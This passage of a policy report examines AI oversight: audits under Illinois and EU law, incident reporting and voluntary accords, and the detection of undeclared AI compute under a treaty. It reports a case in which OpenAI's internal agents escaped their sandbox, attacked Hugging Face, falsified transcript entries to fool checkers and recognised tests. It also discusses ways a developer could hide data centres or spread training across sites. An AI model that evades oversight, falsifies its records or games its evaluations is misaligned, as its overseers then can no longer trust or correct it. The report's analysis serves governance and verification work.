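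The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. These rules prevent an obvious bribe, but a developer that dislikes a critical report can still hire a different firm the next year. The state could reduce this pressure on auditors by assigning them itself, or by requiring multi-year contracts that only the state can end early.

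The developer must give the auditor everything it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but may require the auditor to work on the premises and may limit note-taking and copying. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, how it deviated from the rules, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state.

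This audit can catch a company that ignores its own framework. It is less useful when the framework is weak, because the auditor mainly checks whether the company followed what it wrote. The auditor can't stop a release, although the state's attorney general can sue over a breach.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has happened. The Hugging Face attack probably would not count. Three of the law's four definitions require death, injury or a catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

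OpenAI's agents got round its controls, and some falsified their own records, but lawyers could still argue for months about whether the risk had materially increased. If the attack was reportable and the reporting period began on 20 July, OpenAI could have met the deadline without warning Hugging Face any earlier. Opening files on the Medicare portal would be even less likely to require a report. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a company's agent enters somebody else's system without permission, regardless of the harm that follows.

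The law also protects employees who handle such incidents if they report dangers or violations to the state. The team that saw the agents' activity in May might have included some of these employees. Employees can see things that auditors miss, especially if auditors come only once a year.

DLA Piper (2026) finds the Illinois law very similar to California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, apart from its audit requirement. All three require companies to publish their safety frameworks and transparency reports, and to send risk assessments and incident reports to state officials. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Officials in New York and California will receive the developer's account without an auditor's report to compare it with.

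California lawmakers have also considered how to oversee the organizations that assess AI developers. The 2025 text of SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers, and that certified developers get some protection against lawsuits. If developers could choose among several bodies, the bodies might compete by being lenient. The 2025 text of AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state and that the public be able to report their misconduct. Auditors would then have reason to protect their reputation with people other than their clients.

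### Checks that depend on an agreement

The federal government has so far relied on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company could violate it, for example by dismissing its auditor, without breaking the law.

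Earlier that month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator already working at OpenAI in May might have seen the agents' message board within days, whereas METR's team arrived on 29 July. But the value of embedded evaluators depends largely on whether they can choose what to examine, publish without permission, and stay after criticising the company. METR's team could not publish freely, and the prospect of future access influenced some of its decisions.

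Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tests models only by agreement, has public funding and so doesn't need developers' fees.

| Checker | Who chooses it | Who pays | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | EU law | The public | Documents and models, on demand | It can order changes and impose fines |
| Illinois auditor, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | What it reasonably needs, under the developer's security rules | Nothing, but the attorney general can sue |
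| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | The public | What developers agree to share | Nothing |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR, apart from free use of OpenAI's models | Transcripts that OpenAI supplied | Nothing |

Only the EU AI Office can force a company to change what it does. The others can publish their findings or report them to someone with more power. Three of the four depend on a developer to choose them or give them access.

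### Models that stay inside the company

Many rules begin to apply when a company releases a model, but companies also use models internally, sometimes for months. This use can be risky even if the public never gets access. OpenAI says an internal research model that it never intended to release was behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and a condition on release would not have covered that model.

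That model also had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. After the attack, OpenAI ran the automatic review system from its products on some of the agents' transcripts and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. In a separate test, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and software reduced a model's tendency to attack infrastructure, sometimes by a factor of 100 or more. These are OpenAI's own figures, but they suggest it could have made the internal tests considerably safer with tools it already had.

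Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not cover such tests, because it exempts research and applies only to models on the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico agreed that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. On this reading, the AI Office can punish a developer after a model escapes but has little power to prevent the escape.

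People familiar with the Commission's plans described a broader argument to Bloomberg, that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that argument succeeds, a developer would have to show that its sandbox was adequate before anything went wrong. The AI Office should at least know that a powerful model exists, because the European Commission says the duty to notify the office applies while the model is still in development.

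The Illinois law explicitly covers internal use. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model used internally will evade the developer's oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. A quarterly summary would probably have come too late in OpenAI's case, since the attack came only 46 days after the agents' internet access on 26 May. A drafter could require companies to keep records of internal use that an inspector can examine at any time, as well as sending summaries.

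### Models that recognise a test

A good test result is less reassuring if the model detected that it was being tested, because it may behave differently in ordinary use. This can happen without the model having feelings or a secret plan, since training can reward behaviour that satisfies an examiner without making that behaviour carry over to other situations.

OpenAI's agents read a published paper about the test and concluded that a checker would examine their transcripts when scoring their work. They then looked for ways to alter the record. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts. OpenAI had not set up the check the agents expected, but a regulator who reads transcripts to find out what a model did should take seriously the possibility that they have been falsified.

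Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of ordinary tasks, but recognises 90 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those. The tester would see misbehaviour in only 0.2 per cent of tests. With 300 tests, the chance of seeing it at least once would be about 45 per cent, compared with 99.8 per cent if the model recognised none of them. More tests would help unless the model recognised every test.

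Test conditions can also make a model look worse than it is in normal use, as OpenAI's comparison with ChatGPT's usual instructions suggests. Testers should therefore run a model both with and without its ordinary safeguards and compare the results with records of real use. If only the company uses the model, those records stay inside the company, and testers who can't see them will struggle to tell whether the model behaved typically in the test.

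### A pledge that its author could change

Anthropic promised in earlier versions of its safety policy to pause development of more powerful models if it did not have adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

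Anthropic argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe if others carried on, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do leading safety research. This argument is serious and doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. But competitors already existed when the company made the original promise. The pledge was most likely to put Anthropic at a disadvantage in a close race, and the new policy removes it in that situation.

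Anthropic wrote the condition, judged whether the company had met it and decided when to change it. Outsiders could object but could not hold the company to the earlier version. The same argument supports a law that binds all developers, because a company that obeyed it would not fall behind its competitors.

The Illinois law would only partly solve this problem. It makes a large developer's framework binding, but the developer can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company about to break its own rule could therefore rewrite the rule first. A law could prevent this by requiring several months' notice before a company weakens its framework, and by keeping the old version in force for any model already in training.

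### How large a fine would have to be

A company that decides by money alone will obey a rule only if:

chance of being caught × fine > gain from breaking the rule

The EU's maximum fine is 3 per cent of turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. If the company has a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the expected fine is €60 million. Suppose it could earn an extra €200 million by skipping a safety measure and releasing a model a month early. Breaking the rule would then be worth the risk, and the company would lose money on average only if the chance of being caught exceeded one in three.

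The AI Office can therefore deter breaches by detecting more of them, without raising fines. Raising the chance of detection from 10 to 50 per cent would raise the expected cost to €300 million. If the chance stayed at 10 per cent, the EU would need to raise the maximum fine from 3 to 15 per cent of turnover to match that. More inspectors would cost far less than €240 million, and the EU could hire them without amending the Act.

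The expected cost is probably lower than €60 million, because €600 million is the maximum fine. If the Commission won half of its cases and usually imposed a quarter of the maximum, the expected cost would be €7.5 million. But a company might lose more from an order to change its model than from the fine, especially if it had to withdraw the model in the meantime.

In Illinois the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If a company had a 10 per cent chance of being caught, the expected penalty for a first violation would be at most $100,000. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes, so the penalty alone would hardly influence its decisions. The published audit summary might matter more, because customers and investors could react to a bad one.

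All these calculations assume that the company knows it is breaking a rule. The staff at OpenAI who let the test continue on 27 June misjudged how serious the warning was, and probably weren't weighing a fine against a profit. The threat of a fine may persuade a company to watch its models more closely, but a company that believes its sandbox is secure has little reason to change it. In that case, an inspector who can examine the sandbox and order repairs would do more good than a larger fine.

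## Finding computing power that nobody declared

A developer with a secret second data centre could pass every inspection at the first one and do its forbidden training at the second.

Koopmanschap and Barten split the enforcement of an AI treaty into three problems: keeping monitored chips within the rules, getting every new chip into a monitored data centre, and finding existing chips that owners didn't declare when the treaty began. If nobody solves the last problem, the treaty restrains only owners who chose to declare their chips. Treaty drafters have given this problem less attention than checks on known sites. The proposals from Aguirre and from Al Ramiah and colleagues include none of the search methods that Koopmanschap and Barten list.

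Some of these methods work only if the country being searched agrees to them:

| Method | Who checks | Does it need the host country's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Chipmakers, exporters and the governments that regulate them | Not for sales records, but yes for counting chips on site |
| Satellite images | Any government or researcher who can obtain them | No |
| Aircraft and drones | Governments or treaty inspectors | Yes, unless they fly in secret |
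| Electricity records | Power companies, on an inspector's behalf | Yes |
| Spying and intercepted signals | Intelligence services | No |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and suppliers | No, but the host government can punish them |

### Counting chips from the factory

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so an analyst can start with the number produced and subtract the chips with known owners. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million such chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these too, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

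That million is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, not an estimate of how many chips anyone is hiding. Most of the chips may belong to ordinary companies that have never published what they own. But the limit is too high to be reassuring, because a million chips as fast as H100s could perform 10^27 operations in about a month.

Even a small counting error could conceal a large cluster. An error of 1 per cent in the worldwide total would be about 200,000 chips, twice as many as a developer needs to perform 10^27 operations within a year. An owner could also hide working chips by reporting them as broken and scrapped. A treaty could prevent this by requiring owners to hand over broken chips before removing them from the register.

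An analyst may know who owns a chip but not where it is. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres, compiled from permits, company documents and satellite images, covers sites with only 15 per cent of the chips, or about 3 million. A government with access to sales records could probably locate many more, but somebody would still have to match serial numbers at each site. BIS completed 1,786 post-shipment checks in its 2025 fiscal year on all kinds of controlled goods, not just chips, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*.

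Sales records are also less useful when buyers secretly pass chips on. In NPR's *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (2026), Gregory Allen, an analyst who used to work on military AI at the US Defense Department, says that billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's advanced chips have reached China. A billion dollars would buy roughly 32,000 chips at about $31,000 each.

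### Looking for the cooling equipment

Analysts can recognise a large data centre in satellite images mainly by its cooling equipment. A building of roughly 2,000 square metres can hold 10,000 H100-equivalents, but such a site gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled plants. A row of towers beside a small building is suspicious because, in the United States, only 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones.

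An operator with 1,000 H100-equivalents can cool them with air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that analysts can find most sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody has tried to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They base this limit on a single open study, in which Joshua Clymer built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open researchers can.

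A data centre is harder to find when someone deliberately hides it, especially inside a factory that already has cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures than satellites and can photograph a building from the side, but these pictures show only its exterior. Ansari notes that infrared images can also reveal a data centre's heat.

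### Electricity, vibrations and spies

A power company could look for undeclared data centres by searching its records for large loads that hardly drop at night, when most shops and offices use much less electricity. The search would also find smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mines, with an average capacity of 75 megawatts. A search for loads as small as 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 H100s, would have to cover millions of ordinary businesses. Ansari reports that training the language model BLOOM took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts.

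Visiting every candidate would also take a long time. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. These figures include only buildings that someone has already identified as data centres. A team that inspected five sites a week would need about five years to visit 1,325 sites and 115 years to visit 30,000.

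Electricity records are more useful when combined with satellite images. A building that looks like a warehouse but draws 10 megawatts deserves a visit, even though neither the picture nor the meter reading would be suspicious alone. An operator can avoid the meter by generating its own power, but then it needs fuel deliveries or a pipeline, which may leave other traces.

Intelligence services can search without asking the host country. Intercepting internet traffic is unlikely to help much, because most of a training run's traffic stays inside the building and the operator can cut the outside connection. Sensors in the ground can pick up vibrations from fans and compressors, even at an underground site, but someone has to place the sensors nearby, and the operator can dampen the vibrations. The sensors are therefore better for checking a suspected site than for searching a country.

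Agencies may learn more by recruiting insiders or by noticing that AI researchers have left their usual jobs. But a government may not want to reveal how it got this information, and other countries may not believe its claims. Several treaty proposals therefore include challenge inspections, in which one country can demand that inspectors visit a suspicious site. The host could still refuse, but it would have to explain why.

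### How much a hidden site could do

Whether these methods are good enough depends on the treaty's limit. The table is based on 40 per cent utilisation, as in earlier calculations, and about one kilowatt per chip.

| Hidden H100s | Power | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 290 days | 8 years | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 290 days | 79 years |
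| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 3 days | 290 days |

A site with 1,000 H100s would probably not stand out in satellite images, yet it could break Scher and colleagues' ban on training above 10^24 FLOP in a month and the 10^25 limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues in less than ten months. The 10^27 limits proposed by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre are much easier to enforce, because breaking them would take about 100,000 H100s running for most of a year.

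Scher and colleagues' limit of 16 H100s on unmonitored hardware would be even harder to enforce. That many chips fit in two servers, so satellite images and electricity records would be almost useless for finding them. Inspectors would have to rely on chip accounting and on people who knew about the servers.

A low limit can still be useful, because a small hidden site would take a very long time to go far beyond it. A developer with 1,000 secret H100s could pass 10^24 operations in a month but could not reach 10^27 in a lifetime. This protection weakens as developers learn to do more with the same compute. If the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today will take 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in about four.

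### Many small sites

A developer could also spread 100,000 chips over 100 buildings, each too small to stand out. Training one model across all of them would be the hard part, because chips ordinarily combine their results after every training step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, every exchange between sites would involve about 200 gigabytes and take 160 seconds over a link of 10 gigabits a second. If each step took ten seconds to compute, the chips would be idle 94 per cent of the time.

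Low-bandwidth training methods reduce the waiting by letting each site train alone for longer. If the sites exchanged results once every 100 steps, the chips would compute for 1,000 seconds and then wait for 160, so they would be idle about 14 per cent of the time. But the sites' versions of the model diverge between exchanges, so the developer may need more training to reach the same quality.

Koopmanschap and Barten expect low-bandwidth training to make compute limits harder to enforce, but they don't estimate how soon. Such training would also weaken checks on declared compute. Ansari reports that programs that recognise training runs become less accurate when a developer splits the work among several providers.

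Every additional site needs a building, a power supply and staff who might talk. If each site had an independent 5 per cent chance of discovery, inspectors would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one site out of 100, but only a 40 per cent chance if there were ten. Ten sites with 1,000 H100s each could reach 10^25 operations in little more than a month if communication between them took little time. Splitting the work across sites is therefore a more serious threat to a limit of 10^25 operations than to one of 10^27.

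### Gaming cards and Chinese chips

Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips and leave out consumer graphics cards sold for gaming. Suppose a gaming card does a fifth of the work of an H100 and draws 450 watts. A developer could avoid chip accounting by using 5,000 of these cards instead of 1,000 H100s, but they would draw more than 2 megawatts, over twice as much as the H100s. The developer would probably need more than 5,000, because gaming cards also have less memory and slower connections. A run of 10^27 operations within a year would require at least 500,000 cards, and someone would probably notice such a large purchase.

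Chips made in China create a different problem for chip accounting, because American exporters never handle them. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). This evidence is weak because the article is an opinion column against new export controls and gives no source for the figure. If the figure is correct and each chip is half as fast as an H100, six months of shipments would equal 286,000 H100s, almost three times the number needed to complete a run of 10^27 operations within a year.

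Chip factories are much easier to find than a small data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. Inspectors could therefore count Chinese chips as they leave the factory, but only if China let them in. Otherwise, outsiders would have to estimate production from equipment shipments, company reports and intelligence. Ansari warns that a few companies' dominance of chip production is coming to an end, while some of the devices needed to verify a treaty are still years away.

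### Paying people who report

Small data centres are harder to find partly because fewer people know about them. Suppose each person who knows about a secret site has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 87 per cent if 200 people know, but only about 10 per cent if ten do. Rewards for reporting could raise these odds even where satellites don't help.

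On 20 May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report breaches of export controls. NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026) explains that whistleblowers whose original information led to a fine would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. BIS would have to investigate credible reports within 60 days and keep whistleblowers' identities confidential, and employers could not dismiss or harass them. BIS would have to set up a secure reporting website within 120 days, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

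The House received the bill on 21 May and held it at the desk instead of sending it to a committee, according to Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved a companion bill by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to WTFVote's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* lists the three chip measures that congressional leaders cleared for the annual defence package in early December, and neither bill is among them. Lau and colleagues don't mention the bill among the proposed additions either. Unless Congress passes the bill in some other way by January 2027, it will lapse.

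In July 2025 BIS fined the software company Cadence $95 million for exports to China. Under the bill, a whistleblower whose information led to a fine of that size would receive between $9.5 million and $28.5 million if BIS collected the full amount. People can already report export violations to a Justice Department pilot programme that may pay rewards, according to National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations*, but the bill would guarantee a minimum share.

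The bill would do less to expose smugglers who use shell companies, because whistleblowers receive a share of the fine and a company that has disappeared pays none. It would also do little against a foreign government that hides a data centre. An engineer there would risk prison for a share of a fine the United States could never collect, and the data centre might not violate American export law. A treaty would need to offer fixed rewards, paid from a common fund, and refuge in a safe country for whistleblowers and their families.

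### Whether the problem shrinks

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden compute "determines whether verification succeeds". But they point out that if every new chip goes into a monitored data centre, inspectors need to search only for chips made before the treaty began. Owners of hidden chips could not replace those that broke. If tracking failed, governments could stop production at the few factories that make advanced chips.

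This is a good reason to track new chips, but it doesn't mean the danger from the old ones will shrink. If a tenth of the working hidden chips broke each year, 59 per cent would still work after five years. If the compute needed for a given capability also fell threefold each year, the remaining chips could do far more than the full set could at the start. Two-thirds of the working chips would have to break each year to cancel out that progress. A treaty that restricted research into better methods could slow that progress, but inspectors would then also have to check what researchers were doing.

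If a government worries mainly that a rival will overtake it, a given number of hidden chips matters less as the world's total grows. A million hidden chips would be about 5 per cent of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted, but only 1 per cent of 100 million. At 1 per cent, they would give a cheat a smaller advantage over everyone else, even if they could still train a dangerous model.

All of this assumes that tracking works in every country that makes or uses the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's tracking. They also accept that stealing chips in transit becomes more useful as fewer chips are needed for a breach. A thousand H100s fit in 125 servers, which a thief could move in a few lorries.

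Governments can start tracking chips before there is a treaty. The Chip Security Act would be a start, but it would not cover chips that stay in the United States or those made in China. Each year without a register for these chips adds another year's production to the number that inspectors may one day have to find.
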